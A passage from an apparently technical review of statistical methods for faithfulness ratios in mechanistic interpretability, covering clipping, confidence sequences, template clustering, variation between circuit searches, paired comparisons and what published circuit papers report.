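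Clipping keeps prompts with small denominators in the average but limits each one's effect on it to at most 1/n, which improves on the unclipped mean. These prompts may still matter when comparing circuits with similar scores. Under the earlier approximation for IOI, the absolute value of Y is below 0.5 on about 1.5% of prompts. If the corrupted score is near zero, the denominator is close to Y, and a change of half a logit in X can move the clipped score on any of these prompts from 0 to 1. Together, such changes could shift the average by up to 0.015. The estimates for Asiaee's five circuits span a smaller range, 0.013, and a paired comparison on the same prompts would be a better way to rank them.

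Asiaee defends clipping on the grounds that "extreme outliers can reflect out-of-distribution interventions rather than meaningful causal effects". Patching can put the network in a state it would never reach on a real prompt, and that state may produce an extreme score. This is a fair reason to limit a score of 80, but a much weaker reason to turn 1.4 into 1 or −0.17 into 0. Those scores are not extreme, and a circuit that leaves out heads opposing the right answer can be expected to score above 1.

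A wider range, such as −1 to 3, would keep most of this information. Hoeffding half-widths grow in proportion to the range, so the anytime version at 2,000 prompts would widen from 0.070 to 0.28. A betting sequence should widen much less, since its width depends on the actual variation in the data. Reporting the share of prompts clipped at each end would also help.

### Repeated checking without clipping

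Averaging before dividing removes the main reason to clip. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) divides the average effect of an intervention by the average effect of a reference intervention. It does not clip values above 1, because the reference is not an upper limit. Its intervals come from 2,000 paired bootstrap resamples, so they are valid only for a sample size fixed in advance.

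Confidence sequences also exist for a ratio of means. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) builds one for the relative difference between two versions of a product. It computes a separate sequence for each version's average, takes logarithms, and uses the largest and smallest differences that the two sequences allow. This method is conservative, like the rectangle method described with Fieller's intervals. It requires positive averages and does not use the covariance between X and Y.

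Fieller's approach suits circuits better. For each candidate ratio r, a researcher can bet against the claim that X − r × Y averages zero, and keep r if the money has never reached 20 times the starting stake. With at least 95% probability, the resulting set contains the true ratio of means at all sample sizes, and the method doesn't compute a ratio for any individual prompt. Betting needs bounded data, and a behaviour score that is a difference between two probabilities meets this requirement. X and Y then lie between −1 and 1, so X − 0.8 × Y lies between −1.8 and 1.8.

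Logit differences have no such natural limits. For unbounded scores, Asiaee mentions sequences that assume the tails are not too heavy, and asymptotic sequences whose coverage is approximate but improves as the sample grows. A researcher could apply either kind to X − r × Y and test a threshold repeatedly without clipping. In case A, for example, the researcher could keep adding prompts until the sequence for X − 0.7 × Y lies entirely above zero. If the sequence for Y does too, the ratio of means exceeds 0.7. Giving each sequence half of the 5% error rate keeps the combined claim valid.

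## Shared templates, rediscovered circuits and comparisons

Delta, Fieller and bootstrap intervals usually treat prompts as independent draws and the circuit as fixed. But prompts made from the same template tend to be alike, so 100 of them may carry much less information than 100 independent draws. Researchers also usually use data to find the circuit, and other prompts might have produced a different one. When two circuits are compared, separate intervals around their scores are a poor guide to the difference between the scores.

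### Prompts from the same template

Language models often process different templates differently, even when the task is the same. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and their circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced IOI circuits prompt by prompt and also found clusters. The clusters depend strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 small, and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M.

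A fixed circuit may therefore recover more of the behaviour on some templates than on others. Its residuals, e = X − R̂ × Y, then tend to be positive on the templates where it recovers more and negative on the rest, so residuals from the same template are similar. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of the residuals' variance that comes from differences between templates. It is 0 if the template makes no difference and 1 if all prompts from a template have the same residual.

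The clustered delta formula adds up the residuals within each template before squaring them:

standard error of R̂ = √(Σ (sum of e within a template)²) / (n × mean(Y))

The outer sum runs over templates, and n is still the number of prompts. If residuals within a template are unrelated, positive and negative values largely cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they are similar, they add up to large template sums, which increase the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an equivalent formula for average benchmark scores, using deviations from the average instead of residuals.

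With m prompts per template and an intraclass correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by about 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Suppose the 100 prompts in case A come from 10 templates with 10 prompts each, and ρ is 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, so the standard error rises from 0.033 to 0.064 and the interval widens from 0.8 ± 0.065 to about 0.8 ± 0.125. The 100 prompts give only about as much precision as 27 independent ones. Ten templates are also too few for the usual multiplier of 1.96, and the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom gives 2.26 instead, which widens the interval to 0.8 ± 0.144.

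An intraclass correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, clustering by problem made the standard error 1.88 times as large on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that each appear in ten languages. This implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the factor was 3.05.

Adding prompts to the same templates narrows the interval very little. In case A, unlimited prompts from the ten templates would narrow it only from ±0.125 to ±0.113, whereas 100 templates with one prompt each would give ±0.065.

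The interval needs widening when the residuals, rather than the logit differences, are correlated within templates. If one template produces logit differences twice as large as another's but the circuit recovers 80% on both, the average residual is zero on both and the interval needs no widening. The denominator t-ratio, however, depends on Y itself. If Y also had an intraclass correlation of 0.3, case B's t-ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.3, and its Fieller set would become unbounded.

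A bootstrap can account for templates by drawing whole templates with replacement, keeping all the prompts in each, and recomputing the ratio. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent. With only ten templates, a percentile interval would still be about 18% too narrow, for the same reasons as with very few independent prompts.

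Clustering also accounts for some of the noise in mean ablation, because an error in a template's reference averages affects that template's sum. It does not capture a systematic error that affects every template in the same direction.

Whether to cluster depends on the estimand. If a researcher wants the ratio only for prompts that these ten templates can produce, the templates are the whole population, so differences between them add no sampling error. With ten prompts from each, case A's interval would then be about 0.8 ± 0.054, slightly narrower than the ordinary one. A claim about indirect object identification in general needs the clustered interval and templates that are reasonably representative of how people phrase such sentences.

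### When the circuit itself comes from data

When a researcher finds a circuit on one set of prompts and tests it on another, the usual confidence interval is for the faithfulness of that particular circuit. It treats the circuit as fixed, which is legitimate because the test prompts were not used to choose it. Testing on the discovery prompts would overestimate the circuit's faithfulness, since the search kept some edges partly because they happened to look important on those prompts.

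To estimate how faithful a circuit this discovery method would typically find, a researcher must repeat the search on new or resampled discovery prompts and test each resulting circuit on held-out ones. Suppose the true faithfulness of such circuits varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the test prompts add a standard error of 0.033. A single run's score then differs from the method's average with a standard deviation of √(0.05² + 0.033²) = 0.06. The score's margin of error is therefore ±0.12 as an estimate of the method's average, but still ±0.065 as an estimate of that one circuit's faithfulness.

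*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, reports how much circuits change between searches. They studied IOI, subject-verb agreement and a task that involves completing a range of years, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For the bootstrap, they resampled the discovery data 100 times and reran the whole search each time. They also ran the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. Their circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's, so it doesn't divide by a logit difference. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges found in at least one of the two.

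The published average circuit errors are 0.440 for bootstrap resamples, 0.300 for new datasets and 0.150 for paraphrases. These averages are not directly comparable because the one for paraphrases omits the agreement task, on which both Llama models had errors of 0.74 or more. The table shows averages recalculated over the five combinations of model and task that all three conditions share.

| Discovery data | Circuit error, published | Circuit error, shared tasks | Jaccard index, shared tasks |
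|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resamples | 0.440 | 0.376 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.300 | 0.164 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.150 | 0.148 | 0.80 |

On the shared tasks, paraphrasing and new datasets gave similar results, while the bootstrap gave much worse and more varied circuits. This may be partly because a bootstrap resample omits about 37% of the original prompts, which leaves fewer distinct examples for the search. That loss seems too small to explain the whole difference, since Llama-3.2-1B's average error on IOI was 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. The datasets probably differed in other ways too. When a generator can produce new prompts, using new datasets is a more direct way to measure sampling variation.

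The error rates varied less than the circuits did. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the bootstrap circuits had an average error of 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.027, and pairs of them shared 67% of their combined edges on average. Across all models and tasks, the standard deviation of the error averaged 12% of the mean error for bootstrap resamples, 9% for new datasets and 13% for paraphrases.

Changing the search settings had a similar effect. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations that differed in how they scored edges, combined scores across prompts and ablated activations. On the year task, six configurations had an error of 0.19 or 0.20 and the seventh had 0.41. Yet among those six, the Jaccard index between each configuration's circuit and the most typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1. The errors ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 on IOI and from 0.73 to 0.76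 on agreement.

The IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on most prompts, which limits what we can conclude about good circuits. In circuits this small, one different edge also changes the Jaccard index a lot. For example, two three-edge circuits that share two edges have an index of only 0.5.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only one of their eight combinations, GPT-2 small on agreement, met this threshold. But circuits with low overlap can still work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They varied how common the words were and repeated each extraction on three independent samples.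 The circuits differed in structure, yet edges found with one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared across most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

A confidence interval on faithfulness depends on how much the score varies. The Jaccard index is more relevant to claims about particular edges, and a researcher who makes both kinds of claim should measure variation in both the score and the edges.

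Some discovery methods aim to reduce this variation. Wu and colleagues' method scores edges by following their activations in small steps as the input changes from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. They tested it on four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, and the circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the leading earlier method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 between image-classification circuits from 40 random seeds. The seeds change the method's random masks, apparently with the same image data, so this figure measures randomness in the algorithm. Like the Monte Carlo error of a bootstrap, that randomness can be tiny even if new data would change the result.

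### Comparing two circuits on the same prompts

Suppose two circuits have average logit differences mean(X₁) and mean(X₂) on the same test prompts. Their ratios of means have the same denominator, so

R̂₁ − R̂₂ = mean(X₁ − X₂) / mean(Y)

The two population ratios are equal exactly when the average of X₁ − X₂ is zero. A researcher can therefore test for equality by calculating X₁ − X₂ on each prompt and checking whether the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This test works even when the denominator is weak. An empty-circuit baseline cancels too, provided that both circuits use the same one. The denominator matters again for the size of the difference, and its sign determines which circuit has the higher ratio. (If either ratio may exceed 1, the higher one is not necessarily closer to the full model.)

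In case A, suppose a second circuit averages 3.0 logits, for a ratio of 0.75, and has the same standard deviation and covariance with Y as the first. The circuits' separate 95% intervals, 0.735 to 0.865 and 0.685 to 0.815, overlap heavily. But if X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.95, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.63. The average difference of 0.2 logits is then 3.2 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence that the first circuit scores higher. The delta method, with X₁ − X₂ as the numerator, gives an interval of 0.02 to 0.08 for the difference in faithfulness.

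Checking whether the intervals overlap would be a poor test for a difference even with two separate sets of prompts. Two 95% intervals of equal width don't overlap only if the estimates differ by at least 2.77 times the standard error of their difference, so the false alarm rate is about 0.6% instead of 5%. A gap between the intervals therefore shows a difference, but overlap doesn't rule one out.

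When two models' scores have equal standard deviations, pairing multiplies the variance of their difference by 1 minus the correlation between the scores. (*Adding Error Bars to Evals* has an example in which a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that, in controlled experiments, paired analysis can detect differences several times smaller. It also notes that one error bar per model generally cannot represent every comparison on a leaderboard, because the precision of each comparison depends on the pair of models.

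The interval method must be able to use the smaller variance from pairing. Asiaee compared two simplified versions of a digit classifier on the same inputs and interventions, and estimated that their disagreement rates with the original differed by 0.033. The paired betting interval had a margin of 0.016 and excluded zero, while the paired Hoeffding interval had a margin of 0.067 and included it.

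Pairing does not remove correlation within templates, because one circuit may suit some templates better than the other circuit does. The clustered formula also applies to the differences X₁ − X₂, with their deviations from their average replacing the residuals.

### A noise floor for transfer between variants

Rai and colleagues compared circuits to test whether a model uses the same mechanism for different versions of a task. For example, the IOI variants used a third name, the passive voice, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. They found one circuit per variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 others. They tested whether variant i's circuit transfers to variant j by running it on j's test prompts and measuring how far its score fell below that of j's own circuit. Both scores have the same denominator, so this is a difference of the kind described above.

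They judged the shortfall against a noise floor. For each variant, they drew two bootstrap resamples of its 200 test prompts, calculated the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on each, and took the absolute difference. They repeated this for 2,000 pairs of resamples and set the floor at the 95th percentile of these differences. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. They counted a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors.

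| Task | Both directions transfer | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (136 pairs) | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The floor reflects variation in the test prompts, including its effect on the denominator. The difference between two independent resamples has √2 times the standard error of one score, so the 95th percentile is about 2.77 single-score standard errors. This would be the right threshold for one circuit tested on two separate sets of 200 prompts, but Rai and colleagues compared two circuits on one set. With the median floor, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. If the two circuits' errors had a correlation of 0.8, a shortfall of 2.5 points, less than half the floor, would be enough in a paired test. The floor could also be too low if the transferred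 circuit's scores vary much more than those of the variant's own circuit.

Test-set noise alone cannot explain the failures. The 136 pairs involve 272 transfers, of which 100 failed. If every circuit transferred perfectly and the floor were accurate, only about 2.5% of the transfers, or seven, would fail by chance.

However, the floor omits variation from circuit discovery. Rai and colleagues compared a circuit for variant i with a circuit for variant j, but two circuits found from separate samples of j might also differ. If their faithfulness had a standard deviation of 4 points across discovery samples, the second circuit would fall short of the first by more than 5.6 points about one time in six, even with unlimited test prompts. One could measure this variation by finding a second circuit for each variant from 600 new prompts and testing it in the same way. Discovery noise would matter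 most for shortfalls just above the floor.

A successful transfer means only that the shortfall did not exceed the floor. The largest floor was 21.9 points, so a circuit could lose a fifth of the model's behaviour and still count as transferring. To show that two circuits are about equally faithful, a researcher would have to choose an acceptable margin in advance, such as 5 points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

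Of the 136 pairs, 43 transfer in both directions, but this share is hard to generalise. The object-in-box task accounts for 101 of the pairs, and many of them share a variant, so a binomial interval that treats all 136 as independent would be too narrow.

Rai and colleagues excluded another pair because the full model's score on one variant almost equaled the empty-circuit baseline. This made the denominator nearly zero and raised the noise floor to about 122 points. A paired test on the logit differences would still have shown whether the two circuits differed on that variant.

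### Choosing the best of many circuits

Researchers often test several circuits and report the one with the highest score. That score is too high on average, because the top circuit tends to be one whose score was raised by sampling error. Suppose ten circuits all have a true faithfulness of 0.8, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.033. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.85. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the circuits share test prompts, it will average about 0.82.

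The simplest remedy is to choose the circuit on one set of prompts and estimate its faithfulness on another. If there are no more prompts, Asiaee suggests dividing the error rate by the number of candidates (the Bonferroni correction). With ten candidates, each interval has 99.5% confidence, and case A's margin grows from 0.065 to 0.093. The probability that all ten intervals contain their true values is then at least 95%, so the chosen circuit's interval is valid too. Comparing every pair among ten circuits would require 45 tests and a stricter correction.

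These corrections address sampling error, but even without it, the most faithful circuit may be a poor choice. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) examined 1,680 circuits, from four discovery methods with 30 random seeds on each of 14 tasks. In some pairs of circuits from the same method with the same number of edges, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score performed worse on held-out behaviour. In one group of such pairs, tested with zero ablation, choosing the more faithful circuit lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

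### Scores averaged over circuit sizes

Benchmarks often score a discovery method over many circuit sizes. Mueller and colleagues calculate faithfulness for circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. Their circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. Their circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1, and zero is best. They approximate both areas with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines.

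The rule amounts to a weighted average, and the weights are very uneven because the circuit sizes are unevenly spaced. Applied to the proportion of edges, it gives the 50% circuit a weight of 0.40, the full model 0.25 and the 20% circuit 0.20. All circuits with 5% of the edges or fewer have a combined weight of 0.074. The areas therefore depend mainly on large circuits, although researchers usually hope to interpret small ones.

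The ten scores come from the same prompts, so they are not independent measurements. The full model's faithfulness is always 1, so its score has no error. If each of the other nine had a standard error of 0.03, the CPR would have a standard error of about 0.014 if the errors were independent and 0.022 if they were perfectly correlated. Researchers don't need to guess the correlation if faithfulness is a ratio of means, because all circuit sizes then have the same denominator and the CPR is also a ratio of means. Its numerator on each prompt is the weighted sum of the baseline-subtracted circuit scores, so the delta formula, with or without clustering, needs only one residual per prompt.

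The CMD is harder to handle because it uses the absolute value of 1 minus the faithfulness at each size. If a circuit's true faithfulness is exactly 1 and its estimate has a standard error of 0.033, the measured distance averages 0.026 instead of 0. Noise can only increase a perfect circuit's distance, so the CMD is biased against good circuits tested on few prompts. The delta method also fails when the true faithfulness is 1, because the absolute value has no single slope there. A bootstrap interval for the CMD is unreliable near zero because every resampled distance is at least zero and most are above it.

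Mueller and colleagues designed these metrics to compare discovery methods, so variation between searches also matters here. An interval based on test prompts applies only to the circuits that each method found on one training set. To support a claim that one method is generally better, researchers need to run both methods on several training sets. The difference in area on each training set is then one observation, and with five training sets the 95% interval is the mean difference plus or minus 2.78 standard errors.

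## What published papers report

Asiaee writes that researchers usually summarise intervention experiments by a point estimate, without an interval. The IOI paper's 87% is an example, but there seems to be no systematic count of how many interpretability papers attach uncertainty to a faithfulness ratio. The closest figures are for machine learning in general. *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?* (2018), a systematic review, found that 32% of eligible papers calculated confidence intervals for their performance metrics, and only 3% formally tested a new algorithm against a baseline. None of the papers with intervals derived the formula or cited a source for it. Not giving the formula would matter for a ratio, because leaving out the covariance nearly doubles the width of case A's interval.

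### Eight circuit papers

The table below compares eight papers. Four of them need an introduction:

- Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present an algorithm that goes through a model's edges and removes those that barely affect the output.
- *Failure by Interference* (2025) studies why language models make mistakes with balanced parentheses.
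- *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a way of scoring components on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.
- *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) examines whether simpler internal representations go with smaller circuits.

The selection is a non-random mix of well-known papers and a few recent ones, so its proportions do not represent the field. "Unclear" means that the paper's description of the metric does not settle the point.

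| Paper | Metric | Averaging order | Test prompts | Uncertainty shown | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gap in average logit difference, restated as 87% | Ratio of means | Unclear for the circuit, 100,000 for the full model | None for the 87% | – |
| Conmy and colleagues | Average KL divergence, and agreement with published circuits | Not a ratio | Unclear | None in the main comparisons | – |
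| Hanna and colleagues | Baseline-subtracted faithfulness | Ratio of means | 190 to 2,000 per task | None for faithfulness, significance tests for circuit overlap | Overlap by chance |
| Mueller and colleagues | Distance between the faithfulness curve and 1 (CMD) | Unclear | Unclear | None for the methods, three seeds averaged for a random baseline | Random choice of edges |
| *Failure by Interference* | Share of the correct answer's normalised logit | Probably mean of ratios | Unclear | Unclear | – |
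| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | CMD | Unclear | Unclear | Average of three runs | Random seeds |
| *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* | Baseline-subtracted faithfulness, and the circuit size that reaches a target | Probably ratio of means | Unclear | Unclear | – |
| Franco and colleagues | Circuit size, and agreement with reference circuits | Not a ratio | 3,000 in the main experiment | Standard deviation of circuit size | Differences between circuits |

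(The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero if they are identical.)

None of the uncertainty reported in the table is sampling error in a faithfulness ratio. There is at least one precedent for reporting this error, since Rai and colleagues' noise floor, described earlier, covers it.

It is often hard to tell whether a reported score was averaged before or after dividing. *Failure by Interference* counts a circuit as faithful if its average score is 0.9 "across the test dataset", which suggests a separate score for each prompt. Mueller and colleagues define their behaviour score for a single input and its counterfactual, but do not say beside the formula which order they use. In the earlier example of five prompts, this choice changed the score from 0.851 to 1.86.

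Averaging over random seeds does not reduce the error from the choice of test prompts. If all three runs use the same prompts, an unrepresentative set shifts all three scores in the same direction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also takes the scores of competing methods from the benchmark paper. Without those methods' per-prompt scores, a reader cannot make a paired comparison.

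This matters because the differences between methods can be tiny. One multiple-choice task in the benchmark has only 260 questions, split between training, validation and test sets. On this task, the three best methods for Gemma-2 scored 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08, and the table highlights the best two. The earlier calculation for an area under the faithfulness curve gave a standard error of 0.014 to 0.022, assuming an error of 0.03 at each circuit size. Pairing could considerably reduce the error of a difference, but the printed scores alone do not justify this ranking.

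Sampling error can also affect a reported circuit size. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) defines the size of a faithful circuit as the first size on a grid at which faithfulness reaches a target of at least 85%. Hanna and colleagues similarly use the smallest circuit they found that reaches 85%. If three successive sizes all have a true faithfulness of 83%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points, each has a 25% chance of scoring above 85%. If the errors are independent, there is a 58% chance that at least one does, which would make the reported size too small. Shared test prompts make the errors correlated, which lowers this chance, though never below 25%. The 2026 paper reports the size at several targets, so readers can at least check whether its conclusion depends on a single target.

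### What critics of the field ask for

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has false positives similar to those in a 2009 neuroscience study. In that study, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights, and several components of its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive.

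Méloux and colleagues call for better estimates of uncertainty that go beyond an interval over prompts. Their main concern is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. More prompts from the same distribution may never distinguish between them.

One remedy they propose is to apply the same method to a network with random weights. In their tests of probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from activations, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The comparison would need adapting for a faithfulness ratio, because a randomly initialised GPT-2 small should have an average logit difference near zero on IOI, which would put the ratio's denominator near zero. Comparing the scores in logits would be better.

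A random circuit in the trained model is an easier control. Mueller and colleagues include one in their benchmark, and its CMD is between 0.68 and 0.75 on every task. With their spacing of circuit sizes, a method would score about 0.75 if every circuit smaller than the full model had zero faithfulness. The random circuits therefore seem to recover very little, and the much lower CMDs of the best methods are not an artefact of the metric.

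Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examine a different omission, that of identification assumptions. These are the conditions that must hold for an experiment's result to support a causal claim. One such assumption is that patching does not activate a normally dormant parallel pathway. If it does, a circuit's score may partly reflect a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use, regardless of sample size.

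Their main audit covers ten papers, chosen deliberately and coded by one person. None of the papers has a section on identification assumptions. Five, including the IOI paper and the one by Conmy and colleagues, treat a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it, and three others do so in part. The audit contains at least one error. It describes the IOI researchers as patching ten attention heads, but they patched every head in turn and found a circuit of 26.

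In a second audit, two coders classified 30 papers. They counted 19 or 26 that substitute a metric for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolve disagreements between the coders. The coders also found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of the 30, which Lin and Liu consider a more robust result. However, the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would not normally show such a section. The full-text audit of ten papers is better evidence on this point, even though it is smaller.

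Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, focus mainly on whether results can be compared and checked. They describe two papers with conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too different for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues propose a platform for continuous reviewing, expert-verified guidelines, and a system that tracks which arguments each claim depends on. Such guidelines could require confidence intervals, but these would not have resolved that conflict, because the two papers measured different things.

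*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* reports that, in one set of comparisons, KL divergence ranked the circuit with worse held-out behaviour above the better one in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the discovery method. These wrong rankings are a reason to worry about the metric itself.

Of these critiques, only *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* focuses mainly on sampling variation. It recommends that researchers routinely resample the input data and report how much both the circuit and its error rate change. It also recommends varying the ablation, which tests a choice of method rather than sampling error.

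The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asks authors about error bars in its paper checklist. In the guidelines, it tells them to state which source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. It also warns against symmetric error bars for asymmetric distributions if the bars extend to impossible values. But the checklist question isn't specific to ratios, so a paper can satisfy it with error bars for its other experiments.

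### Three reasons for omitting intervals

*Retrieval is Enough* (2026), an interpretability paper about a tool-using agent, includes the checklist answer "All error bars are much smaller than effect size". This is a good argument for omitting intervals if someone has calculated the error bars, but a large effect does not by itself show that they are small.

The value a researcher compares the effect with also matters. Case A's faithfulness of 0.80 is 24 standard errors above zero, but the data are too imprecise to tell whether the true value is above or below 0.85. Few readers doubt that a published circuit recovers something, so they are more likely to want to know whether it clears a threshold or outperforms another circuit.

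On a task about completing a range of years, Hanna and colleagues describe a gap of around 0.1 between two discovery methods as "small but significant". Their main text does not describe a test, but the gap is probably too large to be sampling noise. They used 1,000 prompts, so if the difference between the two circuits' scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, and the denominator were about 1, the gap would be roughly ten standard errors. This argument is much weaker for the benchmark differences of 0.01.

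Computing cost is another possible reason, but it applies only to some intervals. Delta, Fieller and bootstrap intervals can all reuse the stored scores.

Measuring how much the circuit search varies can take a lot of computation. Testing every edge of GPT-2 small separately requires 32,491 interventions, so repeating the search on 100 resamples would require more than three million, each over a whole set of prompts. Gradient-based methods take far less computation. Hanna and colleagues' method needs gradients at only five steps between the corrupted and the clean input, however many edges the model has, so repeating that search is realistic for a small model.

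Franco and colleagues worked with a larger model, Gemma-2 2B. Tracing one prompt's circuit took about a minute on a high-end graphics processor, so tracing all 3,000 prompts would take about 50 hours. Tracing a new sample of the same size would double this. But their method produces a separate circuit for each prompt, so they could resample the existing circuits to compute a confidence interval for an average, such as the average circuit size, with almost no extra computing time.

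Although a trained network is deterministic, prompts vary, so a result has sampling error unless the test set contains every prompt the claim is about. Hanna and colleagues built 190 prompts from the world's countries and capitals, which cover nearly all that their sentence frame can express. A claim about only those prompts has no sampling error, but a claim about how GPT-2 small recalls capitals in general does, because it also covers other wordings.

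For their arithmetic task, Mueller and colleagues list all pairs of one-digit and two-digit numbers and create about 75,000 addition and subtraction questions. The full list is a finite population, but a test set drawn from it is a sample. If researchers test a random tenth of the list, the standard error of their estimate for the whole list is about 5% smaller than the usual formula gives. If they test a random half, it is 29% smaller.

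### Recovering an interval from printed figures

Readers can sometimes calculate limits for a missing standard error. Suppose a paper gives case A's averages (3.2 for the circuit and 4 for the full model), the standard deviations (both 2) and the number of prompts (100), but not the correlation between the two scores. The residual X − R̂ × Y varies least if the correlation is 1 and most if it is −1. For a positive ratio and a positive denominator, the limits are

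smallest standard error = |SD(X) − R̂ × SD(Y)| / (√n × mean(Y)) = (2 − 1.6) / 40 = 0.01

largest standard error = (SD(X) + R̂ × SD(Y)) / (√n × mean(Y)) = (2 + 1.6) / 40 = 0.09

The table shows how the 95% interval depends on the correlation.

| Correlation between X and Y | Standard error | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| 0.75 (case A) | 0.033 | 0.735 to 0.865 |
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.67 to 0.93 |
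| −1 | 0.090 | 0.62 to 0.98 |

If the correlation is above about 0.86, the circuit falls significantly short of a threshold of 0.85. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, and a reader who doesn't know the correlation cannot tell which case applies. A circuit and its model usually respond to the same features of a prompt, so a negative correlation is unlikely. A cautious reader could therefore use the value for zero correlation, 0.064, as an upper limit.

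If a paper reports the average gap between X and Y with its standard deviation, the reader can calculate the missing covariance. In case A, the gap has a standard deviation of 1.41 and a variance of 2. The variance of a difference is Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 × Cov(X, Y), so the covariance is (4 + 4 − 2) / 2 = 3 and the correlation is 0.75. A standard error or a 95% interval for the gap works equally well, because the reader can convert either to a standard deviation.

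Unlabeled error bars can cause a much larger mistake. Case A's full-model average has a standard deviation of 2 and a standard error of 0.2. If a paper prints "4 ± 0.2" and a reader takes 0.2 for the standard deviation, the reader will calculate a standard error ten times too small. The mean and standard deviation of the per-prompt ratios are also not enough to calculate an interval for the ratio of means, since they give an interval for the mean of ratios.

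For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues give error bars for some of the attention patterns but not for the 87%. If the circuit's standard deviation is also 1.45, the value assumed earlier for the full model, 1,000 independent prompts would give a standard error between 0.002 and 0.024. Even the larger value would put the interval at about 82% to 92%, so random variation between prompts is probably a minor problem. Variation between templates could be a serious one, because the prompts come from 15 templates. If the residuals had an intraclass correlation of 0.3, prompts from these templates, however many, would give no more precision than about 50 independent ones, and the standard error could be more than four times as large.

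### What a paper should print

A reader can calculate a delta or Fieller interval for a ratio of means from six numbers: the number of prompts, the means of X and Y, their standard deviations, and their correlation. The reader can also use these numbers to calculate the denominator's t-ratio and test the ratio against any threshold. If the metric subtracts a baseline B, the means, standard deviations, and correlation should be those of X − B and Y − B.

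Some further details tell the reader what the interval means:

- the ablation, the rule for choosing corrupted prompts, and the averaging order
- any filtering or clipping, with the number of prompts affected
- whether the test prompts also helped to select the circuit
- for a comparison of two circuits, the average and standard deviation of X₁ − X₂ over the shared prompts
- for error bars, whether they show a standard deviation, a standard error or an interval, and whether they reflect prompts, seeds or repeated searches

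If prompts share templates, a paper can report a small table instead of the standard deviations and the correlation. The table gives each template's number of prompts and its average X and Y, which comes to 45 numbers for 15 templates. This is enough for the clustered formula, because the sum of a template's residuals is its number of prompts times (its average X − R̂ × its average Y).

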